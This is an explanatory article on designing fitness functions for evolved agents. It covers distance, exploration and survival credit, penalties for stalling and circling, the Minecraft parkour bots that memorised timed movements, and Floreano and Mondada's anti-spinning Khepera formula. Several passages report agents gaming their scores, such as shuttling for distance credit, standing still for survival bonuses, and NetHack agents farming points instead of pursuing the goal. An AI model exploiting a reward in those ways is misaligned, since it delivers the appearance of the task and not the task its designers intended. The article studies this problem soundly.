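# Rewarding progress toward a goal: how partial credit shapes evolved agents, and why they stall, circle or jump instead

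## What a fitness function does and why designers give partial credit

Evolutionary algorithms search for a solution by testing a population of candidates, keeping the better ones and making altered copies of them. In evolutionary robotics, and in related work on video games, the candidates are controllers, which are programs (usually small neural networks) that turn what an agent senses into what it does. The designer writes a fitness function rather than the behaviour itself. This function gives each controller one score for a whole trial, and the scores determine which controllers reproduce.

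The obvious fitness function for an agent that has to reach a goal gives one point for arriving and none otherwise. On hard tasks this usually fails, because none of the initial controllers reach the goal. Designers therefore also reward partial success, such as getting closer or staying alive. Some agents then collect these rewards without going anywhere useful, so designers subtract points for stalling, circling or jumping about. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) surveyed experiments on real robots and judged that the fitness function is "often the limiting factor in achievable controller quality".

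### The evolutionary loop

For example, the robots in *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale* (2020) had 60 seconds to move as far to the right as they could.

1. The algorithm begins with a population of controllers, usually random ones.
2. Each controller runs its robot for one trial, here 60 seconds.
3. The fitness function turns the trial into a score, here the distance covered.
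4. The algorithm selects parents, here the five robots with the highest scores.
5. Each parent produces three children by mutation, that is, by small random changes. The five parents and their 15 children form the next generation, and the loop returns to step 2.

Even this simple score needed a safeguard. The robots started with a short drop to the ground, and some might have covered a good distance by bouncing, so the experimenters kept the motors off for the first 9.42 seconds.

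Other versions of the loop combine two parents (crossover), or give every controller some chance of reproducing. In a common rule that Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (2011), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the chance is proportional to fitness:

Pr(selecting controller i) = Fᵢ / (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ)

A controller with twice the average score can then expect two offspring where an average one gets one.

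*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), the method used to produce many evolved robots and game players. NEAT starts with networks that connect inputs directly to outputs, and its mutations change connection weights and add neurons and connections. It also groups similar networks into species and has them compete mostly within their own species, so a new structure has some generations to become useful before it must beat the whole population.

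### Why a score for success alone gives no guidance

A sparse reward is given only when the task is completed. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a foraging robot that must find objects and carry them to a nest, where its fitness is the number of objects at the nest. A randomly wired controller can't navigate, recognise an object or find its way back, so every member of the first generation will probably score zero. The proportional rule then divides zero by zero. Picking the five best doesn't help either, because all the scores are tied. Selection is therefore random, and the second generation is no more capable than the first.

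The wait for a first success can be long. Suppose one random controller in a million would complete the task by luck, and the population has 150 members, the size Stanley and Miikkulainen used in most of their experiments. The chance of at least one success in a generation is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁵⁰, or about 1 in 6,700. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) adds that without differences in score, the population drifts, possibly into an uninteresting region of the search space.

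The general remedy is shaping, which means adding credit or penalties for intermediate behaviour. Nelson and colleagues warn that every extra term contains a guess about how to solve the task, and that if the guesses are detailed enough, evolution only tunes a strategy the designer already had in mind. They suggest that designers give partial credit until the controllers can do the task, even if badly, then score success alone and have members of the population compete against each other so that the task keeps getting harder.

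### Credit for getting closer

The most natural guess is that closer is better, and distance-to-goal fitness turns that guess into a score. Different ways of calculating the score favour different robots. The table compares three invented robots, each starting 10 metres from the goal. Scores are in metres gained, and the last column does not penalise retreats.

| What the robot does | Final position | Closest approach | Sum of step-by-step gains |
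| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks to 2 m from the goal, then wanders back to 7 m | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Walks to 6 m from the goal and stops | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shuttles between 10 m and 6 m five times, ending at 10 m | 0 | 4 | 20 |

Each column has a different winner. Scoring by final position suits a task in which the agent must stay at the goal, but it penalizes a robot that nearly arrived and then wandered off, even though that robot may be the best parent available. Scoring by closest approach gives that robot credit for nearly arriving, but it gives the same score to a robot that stays at the goal and one that reaches it and leaves.

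The sum of gains is the risky one, and the trouble comes entirely from ignoring retreats. Write d₀ for the distance at the start and d_T for the distance at the end. If every step back costs what the step forward earned, the sum collapses:

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

If the designer also subtracts credit when the robot moves away from the goal, the gains and losses cancel. The total then matches the final-position score, and a robot that shuttles back and forth gets nothing for it. Potential-based shaping generalizes this cancellation to reinforcement learning. A designer who gives credit only when the robot beats its own closest distance so far gets the closest-approach score instead.

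Partial credit based on distance to the goal doesn't help if that distance is misleading. Nelson and colleagues point out that straight-line distance may be a poor measure of how well a controller is doing among walls and corridors, because the way around a wall can begin by leading away from the goal.

### Exploration, survival and penalties

Distance-to-goal fitness is one form of progress credit. Exploration credit rewards reaching new places, for instance with one point for each new square of a grid laid over the map. The designer doesn't have to guess where the goal lies, but an agent can also earn credit by thoroughly exploring the wrong part of the map. Survival credit rewards each moment the agent stays alive or upright, because an agent that falls over in the first second can't do anything else worth rewarding. *HuMBLE* (2026), which describes a way of training walking robots from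 human motion, uses the simplest form, a constant reward at every time step, to discourage episodes that end early.

Agents can often earn such credit easily, and designers usually respond with penalties. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) set fitness to zero for any robot that moved less than 10 centimetres toward its target, because passive robots might otherwise have taken over the population. A stall cut-off ends the trial once the agent has made no progress for a set time, which also saves computing time. Designers can discourage circling by subtracting points for turning on the spot or returning to recent positions, and pointless jumping by subtracting points for each jump or for energy used. BipedalWalkerHardcore, a simulated test in which a two-legged robot crosses random terrain, has an energy penalty. According to *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*,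 a chapter of the 2025 textbook by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, completing the course generally earns more than 300 points, with a small deduction for motor torque.

The designer then adds everything up:

F = w₁ · progress + w₂ · exploration + w₃ · survival − penalties

The weights (w₁, w₂ and w₃) are easy to get wrong. Suppose progress earns one point per metre on a 10-metre course, and survival earns one point per step in a 600-step trial. A controller can earn at most 10 points by walking but up to 600 by staying alive, so selection almost entirely favours staying alive. Risi and Togelius (2014), in *Neuroevolution in Games*, warn that simple sums lead in practice to very unequal selection pressure. They also note that agents can sometimes exploit composite fitness functions, whereas a high score in the game itself typically requires playing well. This holds only for games whose score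 tracks good play. The alternatives they list include a separate round of selection for each criterion, and multiobjective evolution, which searches for the best available trade-offs without fixing weights in advance.

### One score per trial, or a reward at every step

Reinforcement learning also uses scores to improve an agent, but it uses them differently. The agent receives a reward, a number that may be zero, at each step and learns to increase the sum. Moriarty and colleagues compare the two approaches on a five-by-five grid where an agent moves right or down and collects the number on each square. One square subtracts 5 points. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, estimates a value for every move in every square. In the square directly above the one that subtracts points, it estimates that moving right is worth 15 points over the rest of the path and moving down is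 worth 8. A simple evolutionary algorithm has only each controller's total score. The bad move dies out because controllers that make it tend to score lower and leave fewer offspring.

When each trial in evolution gets a single score, the timing of partial credit makes no difference because only the total counts. In reinforcement learning, much of the benefit comes from timing, because a reward straight after a good move shows which move to repeat. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) removed this timing by merging the technology rewards in Crafter, a small survival game, into one reward at the end of the episode. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, then failed to learn.

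Researchers still dispute whether evolution or reinforcement learning copes better with long tasks, and much of the current argument concerns language-model agents. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, describes a single final reward as growing sparser and noisier per step as tasks lengthen. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, argue that this favours evolution. They use evolution strategies, a variant that keeps one set of network weights, tests many random perturbations of it and moves the weights toward those that scored well. A reinforcement-learning update adds up one term per action and multiplies the sum by the final reward, so under their assumptions its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. Evolution strategies multiply the reward by a single perturbation, however long the trial. The two approaches were competitive on Sudoku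 puzzles with 5 or 10 blanks, and evolution strategies led by 12.5 percentage points on puzzles with 15 blanks. This result fits the argument, but the lead amounts to only about four of the 32 puzzles in the evaluation set, which is thin support for a general claim.

*Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness of giving each episode a single score. The paper's agents operate phone apps. An agent asked to reply to a post on the social network Mastodon often searches for the post's text, which the server does not index, instead of its author. It then scrolls until it runs out of steps. With a single score, a perturbed copy that searches for the author gets credit only if its whole episode turns out better, and randomness in the other steps can hide the improvement. Tan, Zhao and colleagues therefore pool the episodes of the entire population.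 For each screen, they take the average outcome after a given action and subtract the average outcome over all actions on that screen. A copy's fitness is the sum of these differences over its steps, averaged over its episodes, so a copy that makes the better search gains fitness even when its own episode fails for another reason.

Neither scheme helps when every trial fails, because both rely on differences between scores and every score is zero. The phone agent then needs partial credit for the same reason the foraging robot did.

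### Stalling and search stagnation

"Stagnation" can describe an agent or a population. An agent is stalling when it stays still or makes no progress during a trial. A population is in search stagnation when its best score has stopped improving from one generation to the next. Either can happen without the other. A population may stagnate while every robot in it keeps moving, if none gets further than its parents did, and a population in which most robots stand still may improve quickly once one of them moves.

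The remedies also differ, since a stall cut-off ends one agent's trial, while NEAT's rules against search stagnation change which species can reproduce. Stanley and Miikkulainen barred a species from reproducing if its best score had not improved in 15 generations. If the whole population went more than 20 generations without improvement, they let only the top two species reproduce. These rules can't fix the fitness function itself. Nelson and colleagues suspect the function when scores level off late in a run, because by then it may no longer distinguish between the controllers.

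### Wrong score or failed search

When an evolved agent does something useless, that behaviour may earn the highest score. For example, a delivery robot that gains a point for every metre it moves toward the door and loses nothing for moving away scores more by shuttling back and forth in the hall than by delivering the parcel. A better search algorithm would only find the shuttling sooner.

The search can also fail to find the right behaviour even when that behaviour earns the highest score. Suppose a robot scores higher the closer it ends to a charger on the far side of a fence, and the only gate is a long way behind the robot. Driving through the gate would score best, but every small step toward the gate scores worse than pressing against the fence. Pressing against the fence is a local optimum, meaning that every small change to the behaviour lowers the score, although a very different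 behaviour would score higher. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare such deceptive problems to a finger trap, which opens only if you first push your fingers further in.

A designer can often tell whether the fitness function or the search is at fault by writing the right behaviour by hand, where that is possible, and scoring it. If it scores below the evolved behaviour, the fitness function is wrong. If it scores above, the search has failed, and the designer can change the search or give credit for steps toward the right behaviour.

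Credit for survival can lead simulated walkers to stand still. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), Mania, Guy and Recht trained walkers by random search on standard benchmark rewards, and the search produced controllers that stood still for a thousand time steps. Walking without falling would have scored higher, because it earns the same survival bonus plus points for moving forward. But walkers fall while they are learning, and a fall ends the bonus. The researchers therefore judged standing still a likely local optimum and subtracted the bonus during training. *Multitask Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning with Long and Short Episodes* (2022) reports the same behaviour and the same fix for a simulated humanoid with a bonus of 5 points per step, or 5,000 points for standing for a thousand steps.

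Removing the bonus is not always right, though. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), Reda and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train a two-legged walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, then compared the results without counting the bonus. A bonus of 1 clearly worked best. With no bonus the walker struggled to discover a basic gait and tended to fall forward, and with too large a bonus it stood still. Mania and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. Many reinforcement-learning methods train controllers that choose actions partly at random, which keeps the body moving, whereas their own controllers were deterministic and could stand still.

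## Minecraft bots scored for progress, exploration and survival

In Minecraft, a video game set in a world of cubic blocks, some players build parkour courses to cross by sprinting and jumping from block to block. Zipor (2026), in *Neuromorphic Control for 3D Navigation in Minecraft Using Genetic Algorithms*, evolved bots to run such courses. The fitness function rewarded progress, exploration and survival, and penalized stalling, circling and pointless jumping. The bots mastered each course quickly, but what they learned was useless on any other.

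Zipor used the real game instead of a simplified copy, so trials ran at the game's normal speed. A laptop ran the game server, and a desktop ran the controllers and sent their key presses over the local network. Each bot started on a block of bedrock and had to reach a patch of red wool. A bot that missed a jump fell into the void.

At first all the bots ran at once, which overloaded the laptop, and a jump command sometimes took effect one tick (the game's basic time step) late. The same controller would clear a jump in one trial and miss it in the next, so the scores reflected network delays more than skill. Zipor then ran one bot at a time and averaged several trials for each controller. This made the scores steadier, but it also made each course more repeatable, which probably affected what the bots learned.

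### What the bots sense and do

Zipor's first design scanned every block around the bot. That took more than a thousand inputs and was too slow, so Zipor replaced the scan with 19 rays spread over the 180 degrees in front of the bot. Each ray reaches 10 blocks. It returns zero if it hits nothing and 1 − d/10 if it hits something at distance d, so a wall two blocks away gives 0.8.

The bot also receives the goal's position relative to the bot (three numbers), its own velocity, whether it is on the ground, its distance to the goal and an internal clock reading. Zipor reports 33 inputs in total, but the listed inputs add up to 28 if velocity takes three numbers. Zipor does not account for the other five.

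The inputs feed 32 hidden neurons, which feed four outputs. Three outputs control the keys for stepping left, stepping right and jumping, and the bot holds a key down whenever its output exceeds 0.5. The fourth turns the bot's view by an amount between −1 (hard left) and +1 (hard right). The bot always sprints, so it has no output for moving forward.

This network has 33 × 32 + 32 × 4 = 1,184 connection weights. Unlike NEAT, Zipor's algorithm keeps the connections fixed and evolves only the weights.

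### Selection and the mutation rule

Parents are chosen by tournament: the algorithm draws a few controllers, and the one with the highest score wins. In a population of N controllers, the number in each tournament is

T(N) = round(2 + √N / 2)

Zipor does not give the population size, but a population of 100 would have tournaments of seven. The best few controllers pass into the next generation unchanged, and mutated offspring fill the remaining places.

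If the best score fails to rise by more than 50 points for three generations in a row, the mutation rate doubles until improvement resumes, then returns to its original value. Theory supports the general idea of making larger changes when a search stagnates. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) explains that a search stuck at a local optimum for long enough has very probably tried everything within a certain distance, so it can safely try larger changes. The method in *Self-Adjusting Evolutionary Algorithms for Multimodal Optimization* (2020) raises the mutation strength one step at a time, waiting at each step until an improvement at that distance is unlikely. The same paper constructs a problem on which such schemes provably fail.

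Three generations is a very short wait by that standard. A population of 100 would have tried at most 300 controllers, each with 1,184 weights that can take any value, so a pause might just be bad luck. The 50-point threshold is also hard to judge because Zipor does not give the scale of the scores, so 50 points could be half the course or a trivial gain.

### What the score rewards and penalises

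Zipor describes the fitness function only in words. It gives credit for:

- getting closer to the goal, with the reward rising more sharply near it
- exploring new areas
- staying alive
- continuing to improve position
- moving efficiently
- touching the goal, which earns a substantial award
- setting a new record for the fastest completion

It discourages or penalises:

- stagnant behaviour
- repetitive behaviour, such as circling
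- jumping without purpose
- dying early
- getting stuck for the whole trial

Zipor gives no formula or weights and reports no test with any of the terms removed, so the experiment cannot show which terms mattered. Distance to the goal alone might have worked as well, or one of the penalties might have been essential. An earlier Minecraft experiment in *EvoCraft* (2020) is much easier to interpret. It evolved towers toward a gold block hanging in the air, and a tower's fitness was the distance from its closest block to the gold.

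Some of Zipor's terms are also unclear without a formula. Designers of walking robots have penalised jumping because their robots jumped instead of walking, but a parkour bot has to jump, and Zipor does not explain how the program recognised a jump without purpose. The record bonus depends on when a run takes place. A bot that sets a record and then repeats the same run gets the bonus only once, so the best score in the population can fall even though no bot has become worse.

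Agents can exploit partial credit. In a 2021 contest to train agents for the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's goal (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Finds A Way*). Zipor's large award for touching the goal guards against this only if a bot reaches it.

### How two penalties can cancel out

A made-up example shows how much the missing weights matter. Suppose a bot gets 100 points multiplied by the fraction of the course it covers, 2 points for each new block it touches, and 1 point for each second it survives, up to 30 seconds.

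One bot runs at the first gap and falls after 3 seconds. It has covered a quarter of the course and touched 5 blocks, so it scores 25 + 10 + 3 = 38. Another bot circles on its 9-block starting platform until time runs out. It makes no progress along the course but scores 18 + 30 = 48.

The designer notices the circling and subtracts 20 points for stalling. Later, seeing many bots run straight into the void, the designer also subtracts 15 points for dying early.

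| Scoring rule | Bot that tries the gap | Bot that circles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalties | 38 | 48 |
| 20-point stalling penalty | 38 | 28 |
| Stalling penalty and 15-point early-death penalty | 23 | 28 |

Each penalty looks sensible by itself, but the second one undoes the first. If S is the stalling penalty and D the early-death penalty, the bot that tries the gap wins only when

38 − D > 48 − S, or S − D > 10

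The early-death penalty also punishes the bot a second time for the same fall, since a bot that dies after 3 seconds has already lost 27 points of survival credit. Without survival credit, trying the gap would score 35 and circling would score 18, and the stalling penalty would be unnecessary. If the early-death penalty were kept, trying would score 20, which is still more than circling.

Tournament selection picks the bot with the highest score, however small its lead. Suppose a population of 100 contains 10 circlers and 90 bots that try the gap and fall, and the circlers score higher. In a tournament of seven, the chance of drawing at least one circler is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. If offspring behave like their parents, circlers make up about half of the next generation and more than 99% of the one after that.

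This is a failure of search, because the behaviour the designer wants still scores highest. A bot that finishes the course gets 100 points for progress alone. Even a bot that clears the first gap and falls at the second scores 61 after the early-death penalty, if it gets halfway along in 6 seconds and touches 10 blocks. But such a bot would most likely descend from bots that tried the first gap and fell, and selection has removed those.

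Something similar happened to the two-legged walkers in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). The walkers earned points for moving forward and lost 100 for falling, which also ended the trial. The researchers trained them with evolution strategies on a course with wide gaps, starting from random weights. The best score in five runs was 17.9, and a course counted as solved at 230. The walkers moved forward until they met a dangerous obstacle and then froze. One slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out.

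In this case, the penalty for falling was enough to make freezing a local optimum, even without credit for survival. The researchers kept the reward and changed the order in which the walkers met the obstacles. Their algorithm began with flat ground and repeatedly altered the courses, keeping a new course only if a current walker scored between 50 and 300 on it. It also tried walkers from one course on another. Walkers that progressed through these courses crossed the wide gaps.

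### Locking the sprint key

Zipor expected bots that could stand still to develop "coward policies", so he made every bot sprint forward while it was alive. Other designers let the agent stop but penalize it for doing so, as in the robot experiment that gave zero fitness for moving less than 10 centimetres. Removing the option to stop has the advantage that the designer doesn't have to balance a penalty for stopping against the other penalties.

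The sprint lock prevents only one kind of stalling, though. In the invented example, it eliminates the bot that stands on its starting block and scores 32. It doesn't affect the bot that circles and scores 48, because a bot can sprint and turn at the same time. A bot can also sprint into a wall and stay there. Zipor's score still needed penalties for circling and getting stuck.

The lock also prevents useful behaviour, such as pausing to line up a jump. Zipor lists sneaking, a slow and careful walk, among the actions that players combine to clear difficult jumps, but the bots have no sneak key.

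*Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) found that designers commonly removed actions. In Minecraft, they often removed sneaking, because agents can progress without it, and moving backward, because an agent that can go both forward and backward may spend its training time jittering in place. Some entrants in a Minecraft competition also set the attack action to "always on", which helped their agents learn to gather resources.

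The researchers then tested several such changes, including holding the forward key down permanently in Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional platform game. Agents that always moved forward learned about as well as agents that could choose when to move forward. Only the option to move backward clearly slowed learning. In the harder scenarios of the shooting game Doom, agents did better when they had more actions. Kanervisto and colleagues recommend starting with the necessary actions and restoring others once the agent can learn.

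Zipor did not run any bots with the sprint key unlocked, so it is unclear whether the coward policies would have appeared. The Obstacle Tower result gives some reason to doubt that they would, but those agents chose their actions partly at random. Zipor's controllers are deterministic, like those of the walkers that Mania and colleagues saw standing still, so locking the key seems a reasonable precaution.

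### Memorised movements

The bots took fewer than 100 generations to learn to finish a fixed course reliably. One course had a 90-degree bend to the left, and the evolved bot cut the corner diagonally. Another required a type of jump around a pillar that players call a "Single Neo". Zipor saved the best weights for each course in a separate file.

Zipor then tried the saved controllers on courses they had not seen, and they fell off immediately. Even mirroring a course or adding a single block spoiled their performance. Zipor concluded that the bots had memorised a series of timed movements. When the internal clock reached a certain tick, the bot turned 90 degrees to the left and jumped, whatever was in front of it. The clock was meant to encourage efficiency, but it also let the network time its movements without responding to the course.

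The problem here was the score. When every trial uses the same course, a bot that memorises the course scores as well as one guided by the rays, however much credit is given for progress, exploration or survival.

The evidence for memorisation is incomplete, however. A bot that relied on its rays but had encountered only left turns might also fail on a mirrored course. Zipor could have distinguished the two explanations by blanking the rays or stopping the clock on a familiar course and checking whether the bot's movements changed, but reports no such test.

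In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this kind on simulated robot arms. The controllers were large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They had learned from demonstrations, without a fitness function, and succeeded in more than 90% of trials on the standard tasks. When the researchers removed the bottle an arm was supposed to pick up, the arm still reached for the usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. When the researchers moved objects or changed the tasks, success fell to zero or nearly zero in most cases.

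The same weakness had appeared ten years earlier in controllers evolved to play Atari games. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) compared networks evolved on perfectly repeatable games with networks evolved while a random action replaced their own choice 0.5% of the time. The second group scored lower on the repeatable games, but the first group's scores dropped drastically when the test included the same randomness.

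*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) measured the effect with a program called the Brute, which follows the best sequence of actions it has found so far and occasionally tries a change. In the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, while DQN, a reinforcement-learning method, averaged 3,501. The researchers then made the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one. The Brute's average fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123.

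Repeating the previous action has much the same effect as a late key press, a problem Zipor had removed by running one bot at a time. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* mentions Minecraft as a setting where unpredictable delays naturally discourage agents from relying on exact repetition. Zipor had a good reason to remove the delays, which made precisely timed jumps fail and the scores unreliable. But bots that had to cope with some delay could not have depended so heavily on the clock. Zipor suggests training bots to tolerate delays as future work.

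Memorised movements aren't always enough for an evolved agent to do well, even when the scoring allows them. In *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing*, Togelius and Lucas tested several kinds of controller, including fixed sequences of actions that ignored the car's position. Only a neural network that sensed the track from the car's point of view evolved to race well.

### Randomised courses

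Zipor's remedy was to keep changing the course. Each new course was a straight row of cells, and each cell had an equal chance of being a block or a gap. The game rebuilt the row after a set number of deaths. A memorised sequence of jumps was then of little use, because the next row would probably need different ones.

This worked only after Zipor had narrowed the task to jumps of one to four blocks in a straight line, dropping bends and pillars. Zipor reports that within this scope the method "worked perfectly" and that the bots crossed patterns of gaps they had never encountered, but gives no success rates. Some of the patterns were supposedly outside the range used in training. Unless the test rows were longer, it is unclear which patterns these could be, because independent random choices can produce any pattern of blocks and gaps.

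The result also does not solve the original problem. The bot that had learned to turn left could not turn right, and a straight row requires no turns. Zipor doubts that a single network with 32 hidden neurons can handle every kind of obstacle, and proposes specialised networks with another controller to choose between them.

Random courses also make scores harder to compare. If each cell in a row of ten were equally likely to be empty or solid, about 11% of rows would have a gap of five or more cells, longer than any jump the bots were supposed to learn. Zipor does not explain what happened to such rows. If the course changes partway through a generation, some controllers face an easier test than others. A run of difficult courses could also hold the best score down and trigger the mutation rule even if the bots were still improving.

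Zipor calls the method continual domain randomisation, after *Continual Domain Randomization* by Josifovski, Auddy and colleagues (2024), but their procedure is different. They first trained a robot arm in a simulation without randomness, then added one source of variation at a time, such as delayed observations or noisy sensors. They used a separate technique to preserve what the network had learned while it adapted to the next source. Zipor rebuilt the entire course each time and describes no such protection. Josifovski and colleagues added the sources in sequence because randomising many things at once makes a task harder and can prevent the agent from finding a good solution. That fits Zipor's need to simplify the courses, although Zipor did not test the two approaches against each other.

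More recently, *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) took randomised training further with robot arms. It generated more than 130,000 training runs in which objects and furniture appeared in new positions, and gave the controller an explicit list of where each object was. Average success on moved objects and changed tasks reached 55%, compared with at most 11% for six earlier models. The advantage on changed tasks is smaller than these averages suggest. In a separate evaluation, the strongest earlier model was given the same kind of instructions and reached 26% on those tasks, against 52% for the new controller.

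Singh and Kanjilal also tested whether their controller used the list. When they shuffled the positions but left the camera images unchanged, success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. They argue that the list would have been of little use without the varied training, because a controller that always finds objects in the same places doesn't need to look them up. Zipor's first bots had a similar input, the position of the goal, but their course never changed, so they could finish without using it.

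## A wheeled robot that had to be stopped from spinning

Zipor's Minecraft score was the sum of a dozen credits and penalties whose weights are unknown. In *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent* (1994), Floreano and Mondada multiplied only three terms together and published the formula, so readers can work out what each term does.

Floreano and Mondada's robot, the Khepera, is a disc 55 mm across with two wheels that turn independently, forward or backward. It has eight infrared sensors for detecting nearby objects, six on one side and two on the other. They placed it in a looping corridor 8 to 12 cm wide and wanted it to drive around without touching the walls. But a two-wheeled robot can keep moving and avoid walls more easily by turning one wheel forward and the other backward, which makes it spin on the spot.

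### The three terms

At each step the robot scores

Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

and its fitness is the average of Φ over the trial. All three variables run from 0 to 1:

- V is the average speed of the two wheels, with 1 for full speed.
- Δv is the difference between the wheels' speeds, with forward positive and backward negative. It is 0 when both wheels turn alike and 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions.
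- i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. It rises as the robot gets closer to an object.

The definition of V leaves one thing unclear. If opposite directions cancelled out in the average, a spinning robot would have a V of zero and there would be no need for a straightness term. Two years later Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, noted that a robot could score reasonably well by spinning once that term was gone, so V must ignore direction. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, repeated the task in simulation and wrote the speeds out in full. If l and r are the wheel speeds, from −1 to 1, then

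V = (|l| + |r|) / 2 and Δv = |l − r| / 2

The table applies the formula to four simple behaviours. The last two columns show the results without the straightness term, and with the three terms averaged instead of multiplied.

| Behaviour | V | 1 − √Δv | 1 − i | Φ | Without straightness | Terms averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing still in the open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
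| Spinning at full speed in the open | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Driving straight at full speed in the open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving straight along a wall, with i = 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Each term prevents a different shortcut. Without V, a robot could score 1 by standing still, and without 1 − i it could score 1 while scraping along a wall. Without the straightness term, the spinning robot would move from last place to a tie for first. In a real corridor it would probably win outright, because a robot that drives keeps coming close to walls. A robot spinning where its strongest reading is 0.1 would score 0.9, while one driving at full speed with an average reading of 0.3 would score 0.7.

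Because of the square root, even slight steering carries a large penalty. If one wheel turns at full speed and the other at 92%, Δv is 0.04 and the straightness term is 0.8. Without the root, the term would be 0.96.

### Multiplying and adding

When the three terms are averaged, standing still and spinning both earn two-thirds of the top score, because each scores zero on one term and perfectly on the other two. Multiplying the terms instead gives both behaviors a score of zero.

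This applies only within a single step, because the fitness is an average over steps. A robot that spins for 6 of its 80 steps to get around a tight corner loses at most 7.5% of the maximum score. Multiplying the averages for the whole trial would have been a mistake, because it would reward a robot that spent half the trial running its wheels against a wall (V = 1, i = 1) and the other half standing still in the open (V = 0, i = 0). Its three averages would be 0.5, 1 and 0.5, for a score of 0.25, although no step deserved any credit.

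A sum can work if its weights are right. Trianni and López-Ibáñez tried weighted sums of two terms, one for driving fast and straight and the other for staying away from walls. With equal weights, evolution produced robots that did well on both, as it did with the product. With 80% of the weight on avoiding walls, it got stuck on robots that only avoided walls. With 60% on driving, it mostly produced robots that drove fast and ignored the walls. A designer who multiplies the terms doesn't have to choose such weights, since doubling one factor doubles every robot's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. But exponents, such as the square root in the Khepera formula, do change the ranking.

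Meyer, Husbands and Harvey (2008) describe another Khepera experiment that used addition successfully in *Evolutionary Robotics*. Researchers at Dortmund University added credit for driving straight and fast and subtracted the sum of all the proximity readings, and the robot evolved to avoid obstacles.

Recent work on language models has also compared adding reward terms with multiplying them. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), adding a reward for brevity quickly made answers shorter, but performance collapsed, whatever the reward's weight. Multiplying the task reward by a length factor avoided the collapse, because a short answer earned little unless it also did well on the task. *Self-Harmony* (2025) matched the weights in a sum to the influence of each factor in a product and found a much smaller difference. The product led to slightly faster learning at first but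 similar final performance. The choice probably matters most when one term is easy to maximise by itself, as brevity is for a language model and spinning is for a Khepera.

### When every early score is close to zero

Multiplying the terms makes it harder to get started. A Khepera that drives perfectly straight at 2 mm/s, when its top speed is 80 mm/s, has a V of 0.025 and can score no higher. One that runs one wheel forward at full speed and the other backward at 90% of full speed scores at most 0.024. The first robot needs to speed up and the second needs to straighten out, but both score about the same, and barely more than a robot standing still.

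In Floreano and Mondada's first generations, the best robots moved straight at about 2 mm/s, while most of the others rotated in place. Even the best could not yet tell walls from empty space, so whether they crashed depended largely on where they started. Evolution still made progress because the robots' scores, though small, differed.

Floreano and Urzelai warn in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness* that adding components to a fitness function can create more local optima and make the task too hard for the first random population.

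One remedy is to keep every factor above zero, so that no single fault can reduce the whole reward to zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) does this when rewarding language models for good reasoning. For each kind of bad step, it multiplies the reward by 1 − λr, where r is the fraction of steps of that kind and λ is less than 1. But the same change could have harmed the Khepera experiment. If the straightness term were 1 − 0.8√Δv, a robot spinning at full speed in the open would score 0.2, eight times as much as the one creeping forward at 2 mm/s.

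*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) takes a different approach for a robot that walks to a target and then uses its arm. A reward that falls off steeply with distance is almost flat where the robot must decide where to walk, while a gentler one is nearly the same for a 2 cm error as for a 10 cm one. The researchers therefore made the reward steeper as the error shrank. Because they multiplied the reward terms together, two negative terms could have produced a positive score, so they kept every term non-negative by turning penalties into positive rewards with an upper limit.

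### What evolved in the corridor

Floreano and Mondada tested every controller on the real robot. Each trial lasted 24 seconds (80 steps of 0.3 seconds), after which the robot moved at random for 5 seconds so that the next controller would start somewhere else. With 80 controllers, each generation took about 39 minutes, and all 100 generations took about 65 hours.

By around generation 50, the best robots drove smoothly around the corridor without hitting the walls. After that, only their speed increased, levelling off at 48 mm/s in clear stretches, and continuing to generation 200 did not raise it. The formula rewarded full speed, but driving that fast risked hitting the walls. The sensors updated once every 0.3 seconds, so a robot at full speed would have travelled 24 mm between readings, and in the narrowest passages it had only about 12 mm to spare on each side.

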